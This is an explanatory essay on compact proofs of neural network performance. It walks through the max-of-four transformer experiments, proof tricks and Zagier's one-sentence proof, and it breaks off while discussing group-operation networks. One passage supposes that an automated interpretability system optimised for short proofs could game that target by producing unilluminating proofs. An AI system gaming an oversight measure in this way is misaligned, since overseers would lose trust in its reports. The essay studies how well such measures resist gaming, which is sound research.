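# Short but unilluminating proofs of neural network performance

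## What a proof of a network's performance is, and how its length is counted

A proof of neural network performance is a mathematical argument that a particular trained network gives the right answer on at least a stated share of its inputs. A proof that checks the inputs one by one can be very long, while one that exploits some structure can be short. In 2024 a group led by Jason Gross proposed using the length of such proofs to measure understanding, because someone who can prove a strong statement about a network in few steps probably knows how the network works. Unilluminating proofs are difficult cases for this proposal because they are valid and sometimes short, yet a reader can follow every line without learning how the network arrives at its answers.

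A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, and it leaves no explanation of what any weight is for. A forward pass is one run of the network, in which a computer combines an input with the weights through a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear operations to produce an output. The network's mechanism is the steps by which its particular weights turn inputs into outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps from the weights.

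Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the forward pass ends in the right answer. The figure means little until someone specifies the inputs and how often each occurs, which is what a distribution does. A network that reads typed digits perfectly may fail on handwriting. Developers usually estimate accuracy by running the network on a sample, and that works well for averages. A performance bound is a stronger thing: a proved statement that the network scores at least *b* on the distribution. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it as

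E[ *f*(*l*, *M*(*t*)) ] ≥ *b*,

where *t* is an input drawn from the distribution, *l* its correct label, *M*(*t*) the network's output and *f* a score. In their experiments *f* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every input is equally likely, so the left-hand side is plain accuracy.

In episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Daniel Filan pointed out to Gross that a bound of 95% still leaves room for disaster in the other 5%. Gross replied that the proofs split the inputs into cases, bound the worst result in each case and add up these bounds, so anyone who cares more about certain cases can give them more weight without changing the method. The resulting bound may be much worse, though.

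### A computation and an argument

Gross and colleagues build each proof from two parts. The first is a computation, *C*, which takes the network's weights and returns a number. The second is a general proof, *Q*, that for any weights this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. Running *C* on the network of interest gives the bound *b*. The complete proof is *Q* plus a step-by-step record of that run.

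A toy case (far simpler than anything in the literature) makes the division clearer. Take a network with twenty on/off inputs, x₁ to x₂₀, which ought to answer "yes" exactly when x₁ is on. It has 21 weights and answers "yes" when w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ is above zero. *C* can then work like this:

- For the inputs with x₁ on, add up w₀, w₁ and whichever of the remaining weights are negative. If the total is above zero, credit the network with this half of the inputs.
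- For the inputs with x₁ off, add up w₀ and whichever of w₂ to w₂₀ are positive. If the total is zero or less, credit the network with this half too.

*Q* is the observation that the sum is never below the first total when x₁ is on, and never above the second when x₁ is off. This holds for any 21 weights, so it doesn't need a new proof for each network. *C* needs about forty additions, while running the network on all 2²⁰ inputs takes about 21 million additions.

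The shorter computation can give a looser bound. Suppose the network errs on a single input with x₁ on and is right everywhere else. Its accuracy is above 99.9999%, but the first total is no longer above zero, so *C* returns 50%, which is a valid but loose bound. Tightness is how close the proved bound comes to the true accuracy, and Gross and colleagues measure it as the ratio of the two. Their real proofs lose tightness for much the same reason as the toy one. Wherever a proof doesn't account for what the network does, it has to assume the worst. They call this a "pessimal ablation", by analogy with the common interpretability experiment of ablating, or knocking out, part of a network to see whether the behaviour survives. In a pessimal ablation, the proof sets the unexplained part to its most damaging values.

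Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, call the computation a verifier and give it an extra input, a string that encodes somebody's interpretation of the network. The verifier may use this string as a hint about where to look, but may not assume it is true. The verifier must also be sound, meaning that it never returns a bound above the true accuracy, whatever the weights and whatever the hint. Otherwise the hint could simply be "accuracy 100%", and a verifier that copied it would have a very short proof. Because soundness ensures that a false or useless hint can only make the bound worse, Wu and colleagues use the tightness of the bound to measure how faithful the interpretation is.

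The "proof" still has one gap because *Q* assumes exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round. Gross and colleagues describe the two additional error bounds that would close the gap, think existing methods can supply them, and leave this to future work.

### Counting operations, and ignoring the search

Gross and colleagues approximate a proof's length by the amount of computation *C* does, rather than by pages, as mathematicians normally would. A page count would be misleading for networks because *Q* is the only part that anyone writes out, and it is tiny compared with the weights and even smaller compared with the record of a computation on them. The 2024 paper prints no record of a run at all. It reports the amount of computation as a growth rate, meaning how fast it rises as the network and its inputs get larger, and as an estimated count of floating-point operations, the individual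 additions and multiplications. Wu and colleagues justify equating length with running time by noting that one can turn the record of any run into a formal proof whose length is proportional to the time the run took. Equating the two assumes a proof system in which checking time rises in proportion to written length, which is not true of some systems.

Gross and colleagues count the work of checking a proof toward its length, but not the work of finding it. Finding the prime factors of a large number, for example, may take a computer months, but multiplying them together to confirm the answer is quick. Another example, from the networks literature, is the singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a table of numbers into simple layers ordered by size. Computing one takes an elaborate procedure, but confirming it only takes some multiplication, to check that the pieces have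 the required form and combine to give back the original table.

In the interview with Filan, Gross defends the convention of not counting the work of finding a proof on the grounds that nobody counts the hours a researcher spends studying a network either. If the proof includes a complicated string, the difficulty of coming up with it isn't counted. This seems right for a measure of explanations, since a good explanation is no worse for having taken ten years to find. But the convention also allows such a string, or hint, to come from unlimited blind search, and in that case a short proof is no evidence that anyone ever understood anything about the network.

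So far that has been mostly a theoretical worry, because people have written these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says this manual work is the main obstacle to applying the method to larger networks. It still judges an explanation by the trade-off between how long the proof takes to check and how tight its bound is, but proposes to get the proof from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity inside the original one as a combination of a few active features. As machines do more of the work of finding proofs, it matters more what a reader can learn from the finished proof.

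### The line that an interpretation has to beat

Two proofs are available for any network. The empty proof runs nothing and concludes that accuracy is at least 0%, a bound that is vacuous because it is true by definition. The brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input and counts the right answers. The number it computes is the accuracy, so its soundness argument takes one line and the bound is perfectly tight. The drawback of this proof is the amount of computation it requires. If the input is a sequence of symbols from an alphabet of 64, each additional symbol multiplies the number of cases by 64.

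Between these lies a whole family of proofs that require no ingenuity. Suppose there are *N* equally likely inputs and a forward pass costs *c* operations. Run the network on *m* of them that it gets right, ignore the others, and you have proved an accuracy of at least *m*/*N* at a cost of *mc*. On a graph with cost along the bottom and the proved bound up the side, these proofs form a straight line that starts at zero. It climbs until it reaches the true accuracy and then goes flat. With a million inputs and a network that is right on 98% of them, half a million runs prove 50%, 980,000 runs prove 98%, and further runs add nothing. (Picking only inputs that the network gets right means knowing in advance which those are. The list can go in as a hint, and finding it costs nothing under the convention above.)

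Gross described this line to Filan as the baseline of "no understanding in the proof". An interpretation has to beat it by giving a better bound for the same work or the same bound for less. The toy verifier does this when both its checks succeed. It proves an accuracy of 100% with forty additions, which is the work of two forward passes. On the line, that much work would prove an accuracy of only 0.0002%.

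It is less clear how far above the line a proof can get. Brute force on a large network takes compute roughly equal to the number of weights multiplied by the number of data points, since each forward pass uses most of the weights. Gross's target is the sum of those two numbers, which is the compute needed to read every weight and every data point once. A proof could only beat that by skipping some of the weights or some of the data. Gross also suspects that no proof can reach a good part of the graph. For the small transformers in the 2024 paper, he guessed that a proof limited to the compute of a single forward pass can do no better than checking one input. A proof far from the ideal corner of the graph may therefore be close to the best possible one, but nobody currently knows how to tell whether it is.

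### Why short proofs might require understanding

The argument linking proof length to understanding starts from brute force, which treats every input as a separate case. A shorter proof has to group inputs and handle each group together, which works only if the network treats the members of a group alike in the respects that matter. If the groups are badly chosen, the worst-case assumption about each one lowers the bound towards zero. Choosing good groups seems to require knowing something about how the network works. Gross added, in conversation with Filan, that a network that generalises to new inputs must be treating many inputs the same way, so there should be such groups to find.

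Gross and colleagues write that shorter proofs "seem to require and provide more mechanistic understanding". This hypothesis makes two claims, and either could be false while the other is true. The first is that nobody can get a short, tight proof without first understanding the network, and the second is that reading such a proof gives a person that understanding. Their experiments, on small transformers that pick out the largest of four numbers, bear mostly on the first claim. The shorter proofs did rely on more knowledge of the network, but the researchers had already acquired that knowledge by ordinary interpretability methods, and they concede that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

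Gross went further in the interview, saying that finding proofs of reasonable size is "in some sense" "understanding-complete". The term echoes the "complete" problems of complexity theory, where a method that solves one problem also solves a whole class of others. On that reading, anyone or anything that could reliably produce short, tight proofs would also have solved the problem of understanding networks.

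This strong version matters because Gross wants to use it as the target for a powerful automated system that interprets networks on our behalf. He told Filan that such a system needs "a solid target that it can't Goodhart against". Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people or programs optimise for it. He contrasted the idea with an OpenAI project in which one language model described what individual neurons in another do. Those descriptions may be right, but it is hard to tell how far to trust them. A proof can be graded by its length and its bound. But if short unilluminating proofs are easy to find, a system optimised to produce short proofs will produce those, and the target will be as open to gaming as other measures.

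### What a network computes, and how

Gross arrived at proofs partly by thinking about how other measures fail. In causal scrubbing, for example, researchers randomise everything that an explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the network still behaves the same way. Gross pointed out that "the whole network" is a flawless explanation under this test, because it leaves nothing to randomise. Filan suggested compressing the explanation and counting the bits. Gross replied that for a network that finds the largest of *k* numbers and never makes a mistake, the best compression is "it computes max". This short description fully captures what the network does but leaves out how it does it, so it would apply equally to any other perfect network for the same task, even one that worked entirely differently.

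His remedy is to compress the record of running the network on all its inputs, instead of compressing the network itself. A proof cannot just state that the network computes max, because a sound verifier still has to establish from the weights that it does. The central question is whether a proof that a network computes something must also show how it does so.

In the toy case, a reader of the forty additions learns the whole mechanism, because both checks can succeed only if w₁ is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other nineteen input weights and w₀ is set so that x₁ alone determines the output. The brute-force proof for the same network establishes the same 100%, but a reader of its 21 million additions learns only that the answers are right. It is therefore an unilluminating proof, meaning a valid proof of a performance bound from which a reader cannot learn the mechanism.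 Since it is long, it does not threaten the hypothesis, as a short and tight unilluminating proof would.

### Zagier's sentence

Mathematics has long experience of proofs that are easier to check than to understand. A famous one concerns a theorem of Fermat's: every prime number of the form 4*k* + 1 is a sum of two squares, as 13 is 9 + 4 and 29 is 25 + 4. Zagier (1990), in *A One-Sentence Proof*, proved it in a single sentence. The sentence is about the set of all triples (x, y, z) of positive whole numbers with x² + 4yz = *p*, where *p* is the prime, and about the following rule for turning one triple into another:

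- if x < y − z, the new triple is (x + 2z, z, y − x − z);
- if y − z < x < 2y, it is (2y − x, y, x − y + z);
- if x > 2y, it is (x − 2y, x − y + z, y).

The rule is an involution, meaning that applying it twice returns the original triple. It therefore sorts the triples into pairs, except for any that it leaves unchanged. It leaves only (1, 1, *k*) unchanged, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z is a much simpler involution. It also sorts the triples into pairs, and since their number is odd, it must leave at least one unchanged. That triple has y = z, which gives *p* = x² + 4y² = x² + (2y)², a sum of two squares.

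For 29 there are five triples. Zagier's rule leaves (1, 1, 7) unchanged, exchanges (1, 7, 1) with (3, 1, 5), and exchanges (3, 5, 1) with (5, 1, 1). Swapping y and z pairs four of the triples differently and leaves (5, 1, 1) unchanged, so 29 = 5² + 2².

Everything here is school algebra, yet readers still find it baffling. Elsholtz, in *A combinatorial approach to sums of two squares and related problems*, calls the proof "quite mysterious". Chan (2021), in *Windmills of the Minds*, notes that the three-line rule has been called "black magic". Chan had a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, confirm that the rule is an involution. It did so at once, directly from the definition, but Chan still wanted to know what was behind the rule. One can verify that the rule works without any idea why someone would try it or why it has three cases. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World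 Models*, use the proof to illustrate Henri Poincaré's distinction between knowing that each step of a proof is correct and knowing why the steps come in that order and not another. Most people who study a proof, according to Poincaré, want to know both. In the terms used above, Zagier's proof gives readers the result of a search without showing them the search.

Zagier's rule can be explained. Elsholtz shows that its middle case is forced by a few natural conditions: the rule must be linear, turn solutions into solutions, and leave only the easiest solution fixed. The other two cases follow with a little more work. Another explanation is a picture, which Chan credits to Alexander Spivak in 2007. It shows a square of side x with four y-by-z rectangles around it, like the sails of a windmill, so the total area is x² + 4yz. *Formal verification of Zagier's one-sentence proof* (2021) states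 the key point, that one or two windmills fit any given outline. Zagier's rule swaps the windmills when there are two and leaves a single windmill unchanged.

The example is an imperfect match for the network case. Zagier's sentence is short partly because it leaves the routine checks to the reader, and Elsholtz remarks that writing them all out makes the proof quite a bit longer. More importantly, although Zagier's proof is hard to read, its formula contains the reason the rule works, and Spivak's picture makes that reason visible. A short proof about a network could leave out the network's mechanism entirely, in which case no picture drawn from the proof would recover it.

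## A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers: how much of the shortening is understanding

Gross and colleagues tested their hypothesis on a deliberately tiny transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which here are whole numbers from 0 to 63. Its central part, the attention mechanism, sets how much each token contributes to the output. The networks read four numbers and have to return the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and four was the longest sequence for which the brute-force proof was still practical to run. The team trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible ones. On average, the networks get 99.92% of all inputs right.

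### How the networks do it

Each network has one layer with one attention head. The head gives every token in the sequence a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into shares of attention. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the shares add up to one. Each token then raises or lowers the totals for the 64 possible answers in proportion to its share. The last token also makes a small contribution that bypasses the head. The network outputs the answer with the highest total.

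The network does so little between input and output that you can multiply its weight matrices together and write the whole network as five tables. The attention table lists the score each token receives, given the last token in the sequence. The output table lists how far a token would push each answer if it received all the attention. The direct table holds the last token's direct contribution, and two much smaller tables hold the effects of position.

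Gross and colleagues studied one network closely and then confirmed that the same pattern held in all 151 networks. A token's attention score depends almost entirely on its size. The score rises by 1.236 on average from one number to the next, so each number gets about *e*^1.236 ≈ 3.4 times the attention of the number just below it. The output table mostly copies, meaning that each token adds most to the score of the answer equal to itself. Given 50, 49, 20 and 3, a typical network gives about 77% of its attention to 50 and most of the rest to 49, and answers 50. Copying is unreliable for the smallest six or seven numbers, but this only matters if all four numbers are that small, which happens in fewer than 0.02% of sequences. Position hardly matters. When the team set its effect on attention to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

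The attention table is also very nearly "rank one", which means that a single component of its singular value decomposition makes up almost all of it. That component has a size of about 7,800, and the next largest is only about 13. The large component contains the rule that larger numbers get higher scores.

### From 16.8 million cases to a few thousand

Gross told Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that he first set a limit on the proof's length and then saw how much of each part of the network he could capture within it. For example, he would require that the length grow no faster than the cube of the vocabulary size, which is 64 here.

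The cubic proof checks only "pure" sequences, which contain the maximum, the last token and at most one other number. For the sequence 20, 3, 50, 41, the maximum is 50 and the last token is 41, so the verifier checks the pure sequences 20, 20, 50, 41 and 3, 3, 50, 41. If the network is right on both, a theorem guarantees that it is also right on the original sequence. The verifier assumes the worst case for position, so it doesn't have to check every ordering. For each maximum and last token, it collects the third numbers that pass and counts every sequence made up of them as correct. If a number fails, the verifier counts none of the sequences that mix it with others, including any the network gets right, which is one reason why the proved accuracy is lower than the true accuracy.

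The sub-cubic proofs cannot afford to try each third number separately. They choose a gap *g* and treat all numbers at least *g* below the maximum as a single block. The verifier assumes that the block draws as much attention as its most attractive member and does as much damage as its most harmful one, even if these are different numbers. Sequences with another number closer than *g* to the maximum count as wrong. This alone can be expensive: with a gap of 3 throughout, only (62/64)⁴ of the sequences, or 88%, could ever count as right. (The gap can vary from case to case, which limits the damage.)

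The table gives the compute requirements and mean bounds that Gross and colleagues report, along with the number of cases implied by the loops in their algorithms.

| Proof | Cases | Operations | Mean proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 16.8 million | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 179,000 | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about 6,300 | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Both shorter proofs do far better than checking inputs one at a time with the same amount of computation, which is the baseline an interpretation has to beat. Spending 2²⁵ operations on such checks would prove an accuracy well below 0.01%. The method also works on longer sequences. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the cubic proof takes under two minutes and proves 88.4% accuracy on average.

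The cubic proof is 2²² times shorter than the brute-force proof, and the sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter still, for a total factor of 2²⁶. So if understanding produced most of the shortening, it must have done so in the step from brute force to the cubic proof.

### A theorem about softmax

The cubic proof depends on what Gross and colleagues call the convexity of softmax. A small example shows how it works. Pick one wrong answer and ask how far each token would push it above the right answer. Suppose the sequence contains the maximum twice, once in last place, and that the maximum pushes the wrong answer down by 20. The other two tokens, x and y, push it up by 5 and by 10. Before softmax divides by the total, the two copies of the maximum have a combined weight of 12, x has a weight of 3 and y a weight of 1. The wrong answer's total push is then:

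- with x and y: (−240 + 15 + 10) / (12 + 3 + 1) = −215/16 ≈ −13.4
- with x twice: (−240 + 15 + 15) / (12 + 3 + 3) = −210/18 ≈ −11.7
- with y twice: (−240 + 10 + 10) / (12 + 1 + 1) = −220/14 ≈ −15.7

The mixture lies between the two pure cases because its numerator is halfway between theirs (−215 is midway between −210 and −220), and so is its denominator. If the two positions have different weights, the numerator and denominator are no longer exactly halfway, but the mixture still lies between the pure cases. The direct contribution is the same in all three sequences because the last token is the same. So if the wrong answer loses in both pure sequences, it also loses in the mixture.

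None of this depends on what the network has learned, because the theorem holds for every one-layer attention-only transformer, including one with random weights. Gross told Filan that the only insight needed for this step was that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token, with everything else treated as error. That insight may well have guided the choice of cases, but the verifier never checks it, and a network could get a good bound even if the insight were false for that network.

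A network with the same architecture could pay equal attention to all four tokens, but have each number raise its own output score ten times as much as the number below it does. The largest number would still get the highest score, because it would raise its score by more than the other three combined. In exact arithmetic, the cubic and sub-cubic verifiers would both give this network a high bound, using as many operations as they do for the trained networks. The length and tightness of the proof would therefore not show which of the two mechanisms a network uses. A reader could find out by checking the attention shares in the record of the run, which would all be a quarter in this network, but that would be ordinary interpretability done on the proof instead of on the weights.

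The sub-cubic step relies on more structure in the network, because lumping the smaller numbers together works only if the network handles them somewhat regularly. If small numbers drew unpredictable amounts of attention, the worst member of each block would make the bound too weak to be useful. So the last 16-fold shortening reflects some understanding, though the proved accuracy drops from 95.3% to 70.2%.

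### Twice the bound from one line of algebra

Without what Gross and colleagues call the "mean+diff trick", the same sub-cubic proof gives a bound of only 34.9%. The trick doubles the bound, and the proof still takes 2²¹ operations, to the nearest power of two.

For each maximum and each last token, the verifier must find the smallest lead that the right answer has over any rival answer. One part of this lead comes from attention and depends on the maximum and the rival. Another comes from the direct table and depends on the last token and the rival. Trying every combination of maximum, last token and rival would again require a cubic amount of computation. It takes less computation to find the lowest value of each part separately and add them.

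Suppose there are two rivals, A and B, and two possible last tokens, p and q:

| | Rival A | Rival B | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead from attention | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Direct lead, last token p | 8 | −8 | −8 |
| Direct lead, last token q | 9 | −9 | −9 |

With p in last place, the right answer's true lead is 10 over A and 4 over B. With q in last place, it is 11 over A and 3 over B, so the right answer wins in every case. But the verifier adds the lowest values, which gives 2 − 8 = −6 for p and 2 − 9 = −7 for q, so it has to count both cases as errors. Each sum combines A's attention value with B's direct value, and no single rival has both.

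The trick is to average the two direct rows first, which gives 8.5 for A and −8.5 for B. Adding these averages to the lead from attention gives 10.5 and 3.5, so the lowest is 3.5. Neither direct row is ever more than 0.5 below the average. The lead is therefore at least 3.5 − 0.5 = 3 for both last tokens, and the verifier can count both cases as right. In general, if f̄(y) is the average of f(x, y) over x, then

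min [ f(x, y) + g(y, z) ] ≥ min [ f̄(y) + g(y, z) ] + min [ f(x, y) − f̄(y) ].

Here y is the rival, x the last token and z the maximum.

This inequality follows from algebra alone. It holds for any f and g, and Gross and colleagues point out that it would hold with any other list of numbers in place of the averages. It gives a good bound if f barely changes with x, but can make the bound worse if f changes a lot. In the trained networks, the direct table mostly adds a mild push towards larger numbers whatever the last token is, so someone who knew this would know that the trick works well there.

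Someone who did not know where to use the trick could try every option. The paper has 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 sub-cubic ones that combine ten options for one choice, five for another and two for a third. Running all 100 on a network takes little time, and the computation spent searching doesn't count towards the length of the proof. A blind search would therefore find the right places for the trick as surely as an expert would. The searcher would learn something from the result, since Gross and colleagues rightly note that when averaging the rows of the direct table barely weakens the bound, the last token must have little influence there. But this is a minor fact about a part of the network that does almost nothing. The benefit of the trick also depends on the task. With five numbers in the sequence, it raises the bound from 40.5% to 70.5%, but with twenty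 only from 48.6% to 56.1%.

### Bounding a product without multiplying

The "max row-diff trick" is for a verifier that needs to know how much the entries within a row of a matrix product can differ. (Only differences matter here, because adding the same amount to every score in a row changes neither the attention shares nor the winning answer.) Multiplying a 64-by-32 matrix by a 32-by-64 one takes about 131,000 multiplications. The trick avoids this by using the inequality

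largest difference within the row *aB* ≤ Σₖ |aₖ| × (largest difference within row *k* of *B*),

which takes about 4,000 operations for all 64 rows. The price is that it ignores cancellation. If *a* is (1, −2) and the rows of *B* are (3, 5) and (1, 2), then *aB* is (1, 1), whose entries do not differ at all. The inequality only guarantees that they differ by no more than 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4.

This trick requires no knowledge of the network, not even of which components barely vary. It is a version of the triangle inequality and works on random matrices as well as on trained ones. Proofs usually use it to bound what an interpretation leaves out. Some of the sub-cubic proofs, for example, keep only the largest layer or two of a table, as the interpretation suggests, and must then bound the rest.

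The proved accuracy depends heavily on how the remainder is bounded. Gross and colleagues report a proof that simplifies the direct table in this way and bounds the remainder using only singular values. It proves an accuracy of 0.00034%, or about 57 of 16.8 million sequences. Adding the algebraic tricks raises the proved accuracy to 63.3%, with the same amount of computation after rounding. Tightness is supposed to measure how faithful an interpretation is, but both proofs use the same interpretation of the network, so here it mostly measures skill at proving inequalities.

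Gross and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their longer proofs contain little mechanism. They write that before they reach the rank-one attention table, they "haven't really said much" in their proofs "about what the model is doing". Most of the insight before then is of the form "this varies more along one axis than along another". Even the rank-one proofs omit part of the mechanism. They use the fact that the attention table has one dominant layer, but not that scores in this layer rise steadily with the size of the number. The team had noticed that pattern, but they remark that an automated search for short proofs couldn't be expected to report it, because nothing in the proof requires it.

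### Counting what is left unexplained

The main quantitative evidence that shorter proofs need more understanding comes from a measure called unexplained dimensionality. It is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's structural assumptions are correct. To compute it, Gross and colleagues divide a proof into white boxes, whose structure the proof specifies, and black boxes, which it only evaluates. A black box that takes one of 64 tokens and returns two real numbers has 2 × 64 = 128 free parameters. The unexplained dimensionality is the total over all the black boxes.

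The brute-force proof treats the whole model as a single black box that takes one of 64⁴ sequences and returns 64 numbers, so it leaves 64⁵, or 2³⁰, numbers unexplained. In the cubic proof, the black boxes are the five tables. Three have 64 × 64 entries and two have 4 × 64, for a total of 12,800, which matches the published figure of about 2¹⁴. The sub-cubic proofs leave between 2¹² and 2¹³. When the team plotted these totals against the length of each proof, shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained, a correlation they call suggestive.

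Some of this correlation follows from the definitions. A proof that goes through *N* cases one at a time, with a free answer for each, as brute force does, has about *N* free parameters and takes about *N* times as much computation as one case. Adding a fifth number to the sequence multiplies the unexplained dimensionality of the brute-force proof by 64 and its computation by a little more than that, regardless of how well anyone understands the network. This objection is weaker for the cubic proof, which goes through 179,000 cases but has only 12,800 free parameters. However, the drop in unexplained dimensionality from 2³⁰ to 2¹⁴ doesn't reflect any discovery about a trained network, because every network with this architecture can be written as five tables of this size, before training as well as after.

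A fairer test is to leave out brute force and the cubic proof and look only at the sub-cubic proofs, which differ in how much of the interpretation they use. These are the mean results, with costs and dimensions rounded to the nearest power of two as in the paper:

| Sub-cubic proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Mean proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with mean+diff | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
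| Basic, without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9% |
| Low-rank attention | 2²² | 2¹² | 67.5% |
| Low-rank direct table | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 63.3% |
| Both low-rank | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 61.0% |
| Attention without multiplying out | 2²¹ | 2¹² | 31.6% |
| Attention and direct table without multiplying out | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 28.3% |

Proof length and unexplained dimensionality are no longer correlated. The low-rank attention proof uses the best mechanistic knowledge available, that the attention table is nearly rank one. It leaves about half as much unexplained as the basic proof but is about twice as long. Rounding could hide a weak trend, and the networks are so small that there is little room to shorten the proofs further. A 64-by-64 table has 4,096 entries, and so, together, do the two 64-by-32 matrices that a verifier could use in its place. With a large enough vocabulary, the proofs that avoid multiplying out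 such matrices should become shorter than the others. In this experiment, though, the link between length and unexplained dimensionality comes from the large differences between the three classes of proof, and the largest of these differences is due more to the architecture than to anything learned about the networks.

The mean+diff trick poses a further problem for unexplained dimensionality as a measure of understanding. The trick doubles the bound but leaves unexplained dimensionality the same, to the nearest power of two. Either the trick reflects real understanding that the measure doesn't capture, or the bound doubled without any more understanding of the network.

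### Same length, better fit

There is better evidence on the other side. For the proofs that rely on a rank-one attention table, Gross and colleagues compared the 151 networks with one another. The same verifier runs on each network with the same amount of computation, so any difference in the bound must come from the networks. Networks whose attention tables are closer to rank one get tighter bounds. The ratio of the table's largest layer to the next averages about 620. In the clearest of the cases they plotted, a straight-line fit puts proved accuracy at about 0.54 of true accuracy for a network with a ratio of 490, and about 0.59 for one with a ratio of 750. The line accounts for 41% of the variation between networks. For longer sequences and a larger vocabulary, it accounts for 22% to 42%.

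The effect is modest, but neither proof length nor clever algebra can explain it, so the comparison is clean. The comparison supports using tightness to grade an interpretation, provided the verifier stays fixed. It cannot show that short proofs require an interpretation, because proof length doesn't vary.

Across different strategies, however, the proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues recognise this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Their explanation is that understanding makes it possible to compress a proof further, and compression loses detail however good the understanding is. That seems right, but it means that when two proofs differ in length, their tightness is weak evidence of which contains more understanding.

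A third piece of evidence is that the team found no way to shorten the part of the proof about the output table, which every sub-cubic proof still multiplies out in full. They know that the table copies tokens, but not how the network copies 64 different tokens through a channel only 32 numbers wide, and they connect this gap with their failure to shorten the proof. Gross told Filan about a similar experience with another network, where each time he got stuck on shortening a proof, he found on reflection that he hadn't understood that part after all. These reports fit the hypothesis well, but they come from people who look for proofs by understanding the network, and who would naturally get stuck where their understanding runs out. It is unknown whether a blind search would get stuck in the same places.

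### Small errors that multiply

The shortest proofs have a different problem. Once a verifier has removed the dominant layer from the attention table, the remainder looks like noise. It is irrelevant by the usual standards of interpretability, and Gross told Filan he thought that deleting it even makes the network slightly more accurate. But a proof can't just delete it, because the verifier has to assume the worst about whatever it hasn't ruled out, and ruling things out takes operations.

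In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the leftovers in the attention table are small: no two in the same row differ by more than 1.85. Going up from one number to the next raises the attention score by about 7 on the same scale, so the leftovers could offset at most about a quarter of a step. But the attention table is a product of four matrices, and finding the 1.85 figure requires multiplying them out. To save that computation, a verifier has to bound the leftovers of each matrix separately and combine the bounds.

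The largest singular values of the four leftovers are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Their product is about 30, which means that entries in a row differ by at most 43. That is about six steps, so the verifier can no longer rule out that the network ranks 44 above 50. Checking singular values takes a fair amount of computation. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, also measures the matrix's size and takes less computation to check. For the four leftovers these norms are a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10, which raises the bound on the difference to 2,732, or about 390 steps. The network's numbers only go up to 63, so the verifier cannot even rule out that the network ranks 0 above 63, and the bound on accuracy is vacuous.

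The bounds grow like this because they cover the worst case, in which every matrix most stretches whatever the previous one made largest. Leftovers that behave like random noise don't line up in that way, which is why the true figure is 1.85. A short proof would have to explain why they don't, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation that a human could follow. They did get the proved accuracy back up to 31.6% without multiplying out the attention matrices, by using the max row-diff trick and its variants. They also suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour.

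If they are right about the noise, proof length can measure understanding only so well, even when nobody games it. Someone could know everything worth knowing about how a network works and still have no short proof, because a large collection of coincidences stands in the way. The same problem affects what a reader learns from a proof. When Filan asked how much of these proofs is about error terms rather than the core story, Gross said it was "essentially all of it". The story about attending and copying takes very little computation to check, and nearly all the rest of the record concerns things that the network does not do.

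Deeper networks make this worse, because errors also build up from layer to layer. In the proof outlined in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, the error bound after each layer is the previous bound times the most the layer can stretch a difference, plus any new error the layer adds. If each layer could double a difference, an error in the input could grow about a thousandfold over ten layers. The paper studies small language models, including one with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. It gets meaningful bounds within single layers of simple units, but its bounds for a complete model are still vacuous.

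## Networks that multiply group elements: symmetry reduces many cases to one

The cubic proof for the max-of-four networks still required checking about 179,000 cases. A symmetry can group inputs into far fewer cases, and at the extreme, a single run of the network covers every input. Wu and colleagues came close to this with small networks that multiply elements of a finite group.

A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set. It has an identity element *e*, which changes nothing, and every element x has an inverse x⁻¹ that undoes it. The main example is S5, the group of all rearrangements, or permutations, of five objects. It has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 elements, and the product xy means "apply y first, then x". The order matters. If x swaps objects 1 and 2, and y swaps 2 and 3, then xy sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, while yx sends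 1 to 3, 3 to 2 and 2 to 1.

The network receives a pair (x, y) and scores each of the 120 possible answers z. It is right if xy gets the highest score. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs, so the brute-force proof takes 14,400 forward passes.

### One check for 14,400 pairs

Write f(z | x, y) for the score of answer z on the pair (x, y). Suppose that this score depends on the three elements only through the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so that

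f(z | x, y) = g(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)

for some function g that assigns a number to each group element. Wu and colleagues call such a network bi-equivariant. Equivariance means that transforming the input in a given way transforms the output in a matching way, and here it holds for both inputs. If you replace x by px and rename every answer z as pz, for example, the scores stay the same, because (px)⁻¹(pz)y⁻¹ = x⁻¹p⁻¹pzy⁻¹ = x⁻¹zy⁻¹.

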